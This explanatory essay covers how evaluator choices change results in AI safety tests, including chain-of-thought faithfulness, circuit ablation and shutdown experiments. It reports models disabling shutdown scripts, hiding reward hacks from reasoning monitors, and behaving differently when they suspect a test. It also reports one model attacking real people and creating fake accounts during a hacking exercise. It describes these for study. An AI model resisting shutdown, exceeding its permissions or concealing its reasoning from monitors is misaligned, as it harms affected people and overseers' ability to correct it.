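The most common test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a known influence to the prompt and checks whether the trace acknowledges it. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor prefers option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

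In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 39% of the time. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers (judges that label traces instead of answers) to identical traces to isolate the classifier's effect. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 94.8% with one classifier and 74.8% with another. Chen and colleagues used different prompts and a different version of the model, so their figure isn't directly comparable with these two.

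The traces came from 12 open models, which answered 498 questions with five kinds of hint. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The classifiers and the faithfulness rates they gave were:

- a set of 38 text patterns that match phrases such as "the professor suggested": 74.4%
- the same patterns, plus a majority vote by three language models on traces that matched no pattern: 82.6%
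- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer: 69.7%

The 74.4% figure for the pattern-only classifier is doubtful because Young's breakdown of its results by type of hint averages about 82%. The results for the other two classifiers are consistent across the study. The table compares them.

| Type of hint | Faithful, patterns plus vote | Faithful, Claude Sonnet 4 | Traces with different labels | Kappa |
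|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone's opinion) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.5% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model's earlier answer) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 49.1% | 0.11 |
| Metadata (data attached to the question) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 29.3% | 0.36 |
| Unethical (improperly obtained information) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 17.7% | 0.35 |
| Grader (the grading code) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 19.2% | 0.42 |

For sycophancy hints, the kappa of 0.06 reflects a difference in strictness rather than near-random labelling. Almost all the disagreement is in one direction: Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 883 traces that the patterns and vote had accepted, and accepted only 2 that they had rejected. When one classifier accepts 97% of traces and the other 54%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.064, however well they agree on which traces are worst. For grader hints, by contrast, the classifiers' acceptance rates are only 2.9 points apart, but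 they disagreed on almost a fifth of the traces. The rates are close because the errors or differences in interpretation mostly cancelled out.

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models under the patterns and vote (98.9%) but came 7th under Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from 9th (71.9%) to 3rd (81.0%). Each rate is based on about 1,000 traces or more, so sampling noise can't explain the reversal. The type of hint may explain part of it, because if a model switches its answers mostly in response to sycophancy hints, its rate will fall more under the stricter classifier. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale stayed in the top two, and Seed-1.6-Flash stayed last.

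### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young traces most of the disagreement to an ambiguity about whether a trace must present the hint as a reason for the answer or only mention it. In a typical case, a model notes that the professor suggested B, says that it will analyse the chemistry carefully, and reports that it also arrives at B. The text patterns match the mention of the professor and classify the trace as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 classifies it as unfaithful because the model claims to have reached B independently and doesn't present the hint as a reason. With metadata hints, the classifications are often reversed. For example, a trace might say that D fits "the expected format", which matches no pattern but which Claude Sonnet 4 accepts as an indirect reference to the hint.

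Both standards are defensible, but they measure different things. A mention is enough for a developer who wants an alert whenever something suspicious has entered the model's reasoning, because a person can then investigate. But if an auditor wants to use the trace as an explanation of the decision, a mention followed by a claim of independence is a failure. That claim is false, because the test includes only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. Reporting the two rates separately and saying what each one counts would be more informative, as with one-attempt and best-of-K rates.

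Neither rate was checked by humans. All the classifiers also use only the text, so even the strict one tests whether the trace presents the hint as a reason for the answer, which may differ from whether the hint actually was a reason.

Evaluators also choose which text to search. Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), found hint-related keywords in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it in the answer. Some of the gap may have a simpler explanation, since final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a developer who shows users only the final answer can't cite the higher figure as evidence of openness.

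### Google's training run

Whether a training method appears to have worked can depend on the same distinction. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on both the model's written reasoning and its solutions. The concern was reward hacking, in which a model uses shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task properly. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61% over the run. But features of the solutions that indicate hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

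The report gives no absolute number of hacks. If the number rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the counts would have changed like this:

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | about four times as many |

A developer who monitored only the wording would conclude that training had cut hacking by more than half, while one who checked the solutions would conclude that it had made hacking worse. Use of the wording also fell much more than the estimated number of openly mentioned hacks. Perhaps the model discussed each hack more briefly, or stopped discussing hacks that it considered and rejected.

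In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, but the evidence comes from one small run, and other training set-ups might produce a larger or smaller shift. Still, training on a trace can change what the model writes without changing what it does, so a count of mentions is a poor measure of success for that kind of training.

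### Replacing the reasoning

Other tests measure whether the answer depends on the trace, regardless of what the trace discloses. In the filler test, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023, the evaluator replaces the reasoning with dots and asks for the answer again. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the reasoning, and the trace counts as unfaithful. In an unlearning test, the evaluator trains the model to forget one step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

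*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applied these tests to traces that had failed the hint test. With three small models and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of switched answers had traces that didn't acknowledge the hint. In many settings, over 20% of those traces passed the filler test, and for Llama-3.2-3B the figure reached 60% with one kind of hint. For the same model, at least half of the traces that the unlearning test could handle passed it, whatever the task or hint. Gemma-3-4B did better on the filler test and worse on the unlearning test, so which of the two models looks more faithful depends on the test. In a follow-up with two larger models, up to 72% of the traces passed the filler test with one kind of hint. With another kind, almost none passed, except for one model on one dataset.

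They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let p(q, r) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to question q after reasoning r. Let q′ be the question with the hint, and r′ the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Then

direct effect = p(q′, r) − p(q, r)

indirect effect = p(q, r′) − p(q, r)

The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning, and the indirect effect comes from giving the model the new reasoning without the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three tasks, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning is more than an explanation added after the model has decided, and that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the reasoning is unfaithful.

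This is a fair criticism of the hint test as a complete measure of faithfulness, but it offers little reassurance to someone monitoring a model for deception. Suppose a model sees that the professor prefers B and writes a biased argument for B without mentioning the professor. The argument will push the model towards B even when the hint is removed, and replacing the argument with dots may change the answer. The trace would pass both of these tests while concealing the professor's influence, which is what a monitor most needs to know. The hint test measures whether a trace discloses an influence and the filler test measures whether the model uses the trace, so a trace can pass either test and fail the other.

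Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many traces are incomplete rather than misleading. They sampled each answer 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would acknowledge the hint. With 16 traces, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint. This is a best-of-k rate like the ones for jailbreaks, so a rise with k proves little by itself. They reply, correctly, that the rate hardly rose for the other two kinds of hint, which suggests a real difference between hints. But a monitor usually reads the one trace the model wrote, so the rate for a single trace matters more in practice.

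The judge that checked whether traces mentioned the hint was also weak, with 36% precision and 31% recall. The researchers' conclusions held when they repeated the filler and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the hint.

Researchers rarely know the true reason for a model's answer, so it is hard to say which of these tests is best. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited what models believed so that the reason would be known. For instance, a model edited to believe that France's capital is Berlin and one edited to believe that it is London should both deny that it is Paris, but for different reasons. A good test should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the edit. All seven tests they tried, including the filler test, often did no better than chance. Tests that measured changes in probability did better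 than those that recorded only whether the answer changed.

### Removing the reasoning or contradicting it

The result can also depend on what the evaluator replaces the reasoning with. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) proposed a method for making models rely more on their reasoning, and also published results for the original models. On 500 school science questions, they replaced each reasoning trace with either dots or reasoning that argued for a different answer.

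| Replacement | Answers that changed, Llama-3.1-8B | Answers that changed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | 4.2% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning for another answer | 96.2% | 88.6% |

A higher figure is supposed to mean greater faithfulness in both rows. So Qwen is far more faithful than Llama on the first test and less faithful on the second, and with 500 questions neither gap is likely to be noise. The two results are compatible because Llama can usually answer these questions without any reasoning, but follows a contrary argument when given one. Whether its answer depends on the reasoning therefore varies with what replaces that reasoning.

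Researchers also choose how much of the trace to score. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared unfaithfulness with how uncertain models were about their final answers. It found no clear relationship when it scored the whole trace, but a consistent one when it scored only the answer step, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. The two scores would lead to opposite conclusions about whether uncertainty can serve as a warning sign of unfaithful reasoning.

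### Hiding the question

If a model's reasoning determines its answer, the model should be able to answer from the reasoning without rereading the question. To test this, researchers can block attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier words to write each new one, so that the answer can't draw directly on the question.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, used such blocks to build several measures. One blocks the answer's access to the reasoning and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the answers with and without the block:

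D(p(answer | question, reasoning) ‖ p(answer | question))

A large value should mean that the model's answer depends on its reasoning. To check the measures, the researchers compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on cases where a hint had changed the answer. Four judge models found that Qwen acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek in 54.3%, so Qwen counted as more faithful. However, DeepSeek scored significantly higher on the blocking measure. Gradient-based measures, which estimate how much a tiny change to each part of the text would affect the answer, ranked Qwen higher, as expected.

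Jia and colleagues treat the gradient measures as more reliable for this reason, but the evidence is weak. The check involved two models, so a useless measure would have had an even chance of ordering them correctly. The expected order was also based on how often each model acknowledged the hint, and Young showed that this measured rate depends on the classifier. Jia and colleagues also point out that a model can need its reasoning and still leave out relevant information, so the blocking measure could be right about how much each model needs its reasoning even though DeepSeek acknowledges the hint less often. They have a stronger objection to a related measure that blocks the question. Its values depend heavily on how certain the model is of its answer, which has nothing to do with where the answer came from.

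Hiding the whole question creates a practical problem for true/false questions, because the model may no longer know which statement to judge. Wang and colleagues therefore hid only part of it. They varied the share for a Llama-3.1-8B model that they had trained with their method:

| Share of question hidden | Answer changes when dots replace the reasoning (higher is better) | Answer changes when the question changes (lower is better) | Combined score |
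|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.6% | 22.6% | 0.486 |
| 10% | 41.5% | 17.8% | 0.539 |
| 50% | 85.2% | 29.4% | 0.723 |
| 70% | 89.6% | 42.8% | 0.728 |
| 80% | 93.0% | 48.0% | 0.723 |
| 100% | 95.0% | 65.0% | 0.654 |

The best share to hide is 100% on the filler test, 10% on the test that changes the question, and 70% on the combined score for these and two other tests. Wang and colleagues chose 80%, partly because it gave the highest accuracy.

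Both trends are partly side effects of hiding the question. Once it is hidden, replacing the reasoning with dots leaves the model with almost no information, so its answer is bound to change more often. The rise in the third column is harder to explain. When the whole question is hidden, the answer can't draw on it directly, yet changing the question still changed 65% of the answers. The model's internal representation of the reasoning may still carry information about the question. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the model struggles to keep its true/false decision steady without the question. If so, the test counts instability as reliance on the question.

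On the science questions, the trained Llama model changed its answer in 63.6% of filler tests when the researchers blocked attention to the question, but in only 37.4% when they deleted the question before asking for the answer. Deletion also removes what the model absorbed from the question while reasoning, which blocking leaves in place. Researchers who report only that they "removed" the question omit a choice that changed this result by 26 points.

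Researchers faced a similar choice in older tests of social bias for masked language models such as BERT, which fill in hidden words instead of writing text. These tests compare a stereotyped sentence with a version about another group. The original 2020 version of CrowS-Pairs hid the words that the two sentences share, one at a time, and compared how well the model predicted them. StereoSet hid the words that differ. In 2022, Kaneko and Bollegala argued that hiding words distorts such scores, partly because some words are more common than others, and proposed scoring every word with nothing hidden. Bias scores from different schemes therefore can't be compared.

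### Removing parts of the network

Some researchers look for faithful explanations inside the network instead of in the text it generates. They propose a circuit, a small set of components that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. They then test the circuit by ablating (disabling) the other components and checking whether the behaviour survives. A disabled component still has to output something, so the researchers must choose a replacement for its normal output. The usual options are zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt (resampling).

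An invented example shows how the choice can reverse a comparison. On one prompt, a network scores the right answer 10 units above the wrong one, and this gap is the sum of its components' contributions. Circuit A contributes 6 units, and the components outside it contribute 4. Those outside components contribute 3 on average over many prompts and −1 on the prompt used for resampling. Circuit B contributes 7 units, and the components outside it contribute 3 on the first prompt, 0 on average and −1 on the resampling prompt. The table shows how much of the gap each circuit preserves.

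| Replacement for the other components | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 60% | 70% |
| Average output | 90% | 70% |
| Output on another prompt | 50% | 60% |

Circuit A is a better explanation than circuit B if the researcher uses averages, and a worse one otherwise. If the field accepted circuits that preserve at least 80% of a behaviour, A would pass only with averages and B would never pass.

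Real networks show the same sensitivity. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda studied activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal values between a run on a normal prompt and a run on a corrupted one to see which components matter. They found that corrupting the prompt with random noise could identify different components than swapping in a similar word. They generally preferred swapping words, because noise can put the network in a state that never arises in normal use.

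In 2024, Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested published circuits. One of the best-known circuits in the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its discoverers had reported that it preserved 87% of the network's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method by changing the replacement values and whether they disabled whole components or only the connections between them. The circuits' scores changed substantially, and the researchers argued that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

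In the example with Mary and John, averages over similar sentences still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right one. With zeros, the circuit may also have to supply that information. Averages are therefore reasonable for testing how the network chooses between the names, but they can't show that the circuit produces the whole behaviour on its own. Zeros are a stricter test of that broader claim, though a circuit can fail it just because the rest of the network never outputs zeros in normal use.

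## Wording the scenario in tests of model behaviour

Some evaluations test whether a model will resist being shut down, deceive someone or pursue aims of its own. The evaluator puts the model in a story or a working computer environment, gives it a task and introduces a conflict, such as a notice that the machine will switch off before the model can finish. The scenario's wording sets what the model's job is, who may give it orders and which orders take priority, so changing one sentence can change which action counts as obedient.

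### The shutdown dispute

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. Some models edited or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs (*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, 2025). Palisade had not told the models in those runs to accept shutdown. When it added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run.

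Critics objected that these instructions conflicted, since a model that allows the shutdown can't finish the problems. In July 2025 Palisade tried four clearer wordings. The mildest told the model to allow shutdown even if it had not completed the task, and the strongest put this above "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs with the mildest wording. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, made resistance more common. This is the opposite of what OpenAI intends, since it trains its models to give developers priority over users.

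Google DeepMind's interpretability team soon published its own version of the test. When Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply, the researchers found that the reason given in its reasoning was the need to finish the task or save its progress. They rewrote the instructions to give shutdown priority and to explain that complying meant continuing to request the next problem. Gemini's compliance rose from 84% to 100% over 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their runs. Compliance stayed at 100% when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced.

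A participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, later tried both sets of instructions on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with DeepMind's. When a model never resists in 100 runs, its true rate of resistance could be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 runs, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%.

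The two teams also defined failure differently. DeepMind counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem, while Palisade counted only successful interference with the shutdown. This probably explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in Palisade's test but only 84% of the time in DeepMind's. *SurvAIval* (2026) lists four forms of self-preservation: open objection, delay, covert action such as a false report, and interference with the shutdown mechanism. A model that objects and then stops working would count as resisting under a definition that includes objection, but not under one limited to interference.

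The effect of one sentence in a prompt can also depend on another. Palisade warned models that they would "never run again" after the shutdown, and resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. DeepMind's similar warning had no effect, but its instructions had already said which order took priority. This suggests that threatening wording matters mainly when the priority is unclear, which a test with only one set of instructions would not have shown.

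The teams disagreed less about motive than readers might assume from the headlines. Palisade's researchers told a reader they did not think a survival drive explained most of what they saw well. The teams still disagree about how worrying a drive to finish the task is. If one sentence removes the behaviour, developers can treat it as an accident caused by unclear instructions. But theorists had long predicted that an agent would resist shutdown, even without a fear of death, because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. Developers also can't write a clarifying sentence for every conflict an agent will meet.

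Palisade later tested 13 models. According to Thorstad's philosophical critique, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when not instructed to allow it. Adding such an instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even at the expense of its task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took absolute priority.

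Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model out of 13, but that conclusion depends on where the instruction goes. According to BlueDot's account of the same research, Palisade measured resistance of 23.4% for o4-mini over 1,000 runs when the instruction was in the system prompt.

### Tests that build in the objection

In 2026, evaluators began to vary the disputed features deliberately. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model had to finish an analysis before its virtual machine shut down, and could cheat by tampering with the shutdown controls. Each task had eight variants, which differed in features such as monitoring, the clarity of the rules, the stakes and whether the official procedure worked. Software checked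 the final state of the computer, so the main results did not depend on a judge's interpretation of the model's motives.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. Calling the task critical or adding existential language had no comparable effect. This fits the task-completion explanation better than a general survival drive. The 5.1% is harder to interpret because it averages over variants the researchers chose, including two in which the rules permitted the shortcut. Two Gemini models also accounted for about two thirds of the cases.

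*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different ambiguity. An agent that reads "stop now" in the middle of a task may not know whether its operator wrote the message or an attacker planted it. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a way to check the sender's digital signature. They also ran a version without the check. In a third test, they hid a request in files or data the agent was reading, and the right response was to carry on with the task.

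The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The middle columns show how often each model failed to stop for a genuine request.

| Model | With signature check | Without check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
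| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 was the most compliant model with the signature check and the third least compliant without it. It swapped places with DeepSeek, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain the change. Without the check, the 95% intervals for non-compliance were 17.3% to 29.3% for Fable 5 and 4.3% to 9.3% for DeepSeek. Fable 5 also ignored all but one of the planted requests, so much of its 23% non-compliance rate may reflect caution about forged orders. An evaluator who didn't use the signature check would have counted any such caution as resistance to shutdown.

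The wording of the request mattered too. Without the check, models failed to stop for 31.1% of requests that cited a nearly exhausted token budget, but for only 3.1% of those that cited a human overseer's emergency halt. Some models seem to have treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. In one run, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". With the check, requests that cited scheduled shutdowns and production incidents caused the most failures on the same tasks, so no single wording is always the hardest.

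Clear authority did not remove the behaviour entirely. On recorded sessions of real software developers, models failed to stop for 1.4% of requests, and in 60.8% of those cases they had already verified the signature. The failure rate slightly overstates resistance, because in 18.5% of the failures that the researchers classified by stated reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing shutdown, which looks more like a mistake with the controls.

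### What one result can support

Gupta and colleagues see the shutdown dispute as part of a wider problem. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, they argue that researchers often show what a model did and then describe it in words that imply why it did it, such as "scheming" or "self-preservation". They want the evidence to match the claim. To report a behaviour, a researcher needs a defined setting and a way of scoring it. To claim that the behaviour has harmful effects, the researcher must show them across reasonable changes in wording, user and setting. A causal explanation needs experiments that change the suspected cause and test alternative explanations.

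Gupta and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B models fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic and scatological data gave misaligned answers in 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent responses, respectively, although researchers usually attribute emergent misalignment to harmful training data such as insecure code. Nadaf's models trained on insecure code did so in 1.8% to 5.2%. The models and judges differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a researcher who finds a 5% rate after training on insecure code has little basis for attributing it to the code without also training a control model on harmless data.

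Scoring choices can change the measured rate by as much as the effect being studied. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical responses with different judges and rules for borderline scores, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. These differences don't account for much larger effects, such as the 25% that Dubiński and colleagues measured with a coding prompt.

Demanding stronger evidence can delay the response to a real danger, as it did with the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Acting early makes sense when missing a danger would be far worse than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues accept this argument and think behavioural evidence can justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting, as long as nobody presents it as proof of a motive.

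A single real instance of unsanctioned behaviour can matter even if its rate depends on the scenario's wording. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

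The incident is strong evidence for the existence claim that a model can do this. Such a claim needs only one scenario in which the behaviour really occurred and wasn't asked for. Finding no cases under other wordings doesn't refute it. DeepMind's 500 runs without resistance from o3 are compatible with Palisade's 79 cases in 100, because the instructions differed.

The same incident provides little evidence of how often Mythos 5 attacks real people. Nine of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%, but the interval covers only chance variation within that exercise. Estimating the rate in use requires averaging r(s) over many scenarios, weighted by how often situations like them arise. To support a claim about motive, evaluators need to know which changes to the scenario raise or lower r(s), so they need variants that separate the possible reasons, as *Instrumental Choices* does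 with blocked procedures and existential language.

Thorstad makes a similar distinction about catastrophe. He thinks few critics would deny that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones probably will. He is right that a maths exercise with nothing serious at stake doesn't show that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. But a developer has good reason to fix an agent that disables its shutdown script, even without evidence that future systems would resist in a catastrophe.

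### When the model suspects a test

Changing the wording can also change whether the model thinks the scenario is real. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model may not have believed that it was, but evaluators can no longer assume that a model believes their scenario is real.

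Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If one wording of the scenario makes it suspect a test in half of runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. If another wording makes it suspect a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate is 3.8%. The model seems safer under the second wording, although the 2% and 20% rates haven't changed.

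*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post its author calls very tentative, provides some evidence from a quick experiment that a scenario's wording can affect how models compare. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model's apparent advantage therefore grew from 23 to 46 percentage points. The experiment used one environment built to tempt models into cheating, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

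Models that suspect a test don't always behave better. In DeepMind's shutdown test, Gemini sometimes failed to comply even when it had been told in advance to allow shutdown. In 89% of those cases, it wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. The researchers gave no such figure for compliant runs, so this doesn't establish that suspicion caused the failures. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of the AISI hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

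Evaluators therefore need to know how suspicion of a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how common that suspicion is. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

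Counting suspicious remarks in a model's written reasoning is a weak way to measure how suspicious it is. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored. Mentioning monitoring in the scenario could therefore make a model more suspicious while reducing the number of suspicious remarks it writes.

Setting a test in real work may help disguise it. Biyani and colleagues built shutdown tests from real developers' sessions, and outside judges found them significantly harder to recognise as tests than those built from benchmark tasks. Qwen failed more often on the real sessions than on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs (6.1% against 0.9%), while DeepSeek failed less often (1.7% against 3.6%). The tasks and the software interface also differed, so these differences can't be attributed solely to whether the models suspected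 a test.

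## How to run a multiverse or specification-curve analysis

In a multiverse analysis, an evaluator who has several defensible specifications runs all of them and reports every result. A specification curve sorts those results by size and shows which choices produced each one, often with a test of whether chance could explain the whole set. Both methods come from the social sciences.

### Fertile days and hurricane names

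A team of psychologists and statisticians introduced multiverse analysis in 2016 by reanalysing two studies of fertility and women's religious and political attitudes. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious. The researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle were fertile, and whether a woman "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single. The team listed five such choices and took the alternatives from the same researchers' other papers where it could. This gave 180 combinations for the first study. The team removed 60 as inconsistent, such as those that used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to estimate their fertile days.

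The published result for the first study had a p-value of 0.012, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. Only 7 of the remaining 120 specifications fell below it. In the second study 88 of 210 did, and the results depended heavily on how the researcher classified women who gave the ambiguous answer about dating. A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the 210 specifications to 70. The analysis therefore showed how fragile the existing result was and what to fix in the next study.

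Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, developed the specification curve at about the same time. *Specification Curve*, their 2015 working paper, applied it to a 2014 claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Critics had published four replies to that claim, most with a different preferred analysis.

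The working paper identifies five main choices, including which extreme storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name and which type of regression to use. The original study left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey, after an initial analysis that included them. The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), lists six reasonable rules for extreme storms, which leave out from none to five.

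In the working paper, the choices combine into 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, with a median of 1.63 more. The estimate had the sign predicted in the original study in 1,704 specifications, but was statistically significant in only 37. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that readers don't need to settle the dispute between the original study and its critics, because even if they accept the study's choice of storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice makes the effect non-significant.

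To test the curve as a whole, they shuffled the names among the storms, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They did this 500 times, running all 1,728 specifications each time. In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, which gives a p-value of 0.85. The median effect (p = 0.46) and the share of estimates with the predicted sign (p = 0.16) were also unremarkable, so the real names did not predict deaths significantly better than shuffled ones.

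### The procedure

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give a general guide to multiverse analysis for researchers in any field. Adapted to a safety evaluation, and with the joint test added, the steps are:

1. State the claim and the estimand. "Model A is safer than Model B" is too vague. "Model A gives usable instructions less often than Model B when a user makes a harmful request once" settles the definition of harm and the number of attempts. The evaluator also picks the result to follow, such as a difference between two rates.
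2. List every choice between the claim and the final number, with the options for each. Published evaluations, the defaults of common harnesses and colleagues who would have done it differently are all good sources.
3. Keep the defensible options. Short and colleagues ask whether an option would survive peer review if it were the only one the researcher had used. A token limit that cuts off every answer would not. Options that duplicate each other should go too, such as thresholds of 25 and 30 for a judge that gives only round scores, because they count one result twice.
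4. Decide which of the remaining options are equivalent, and put the others in separate analyses.
5. Remove combinations that don't work together. A parser that reads only the last line is reasonable if the prompt asks for the answer there, and unreasonable if it doesn't.
6. Write down the list, with reasons, before seeing the results, so that nobody can drop the specifications that gave unwelcome answers.
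7. Run every specification, or a random sample if there are too many. Six choices with four options each give 4,096 specifications. A random 200 of them would estimate the share that favours one model to within about 7 percentage points. Picking 200 by hand would bring back the problem that the method is meant to solve.
8. Sort the results by size and plot them, each with its confidence interval, above a grid that marks the options behind it.
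9. Test the whole curve against what chance would produce.
10. Compare the results option by option to find the choice that moves them most.

The result of the fourth step decides how to read everything after it.

### Which choices may be pooled

Two defensible options aren't always interchangeable. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) sorts choices by what a researcher can justify before seeing the results. Options are equivalent if there is good reason to expect them to answer the same question about equally well. They are non-equivalent if one is a better measure of the construct, if they estimate different effects, or if one is much more precise. If the researcher can't tell, the choice is uncertain.

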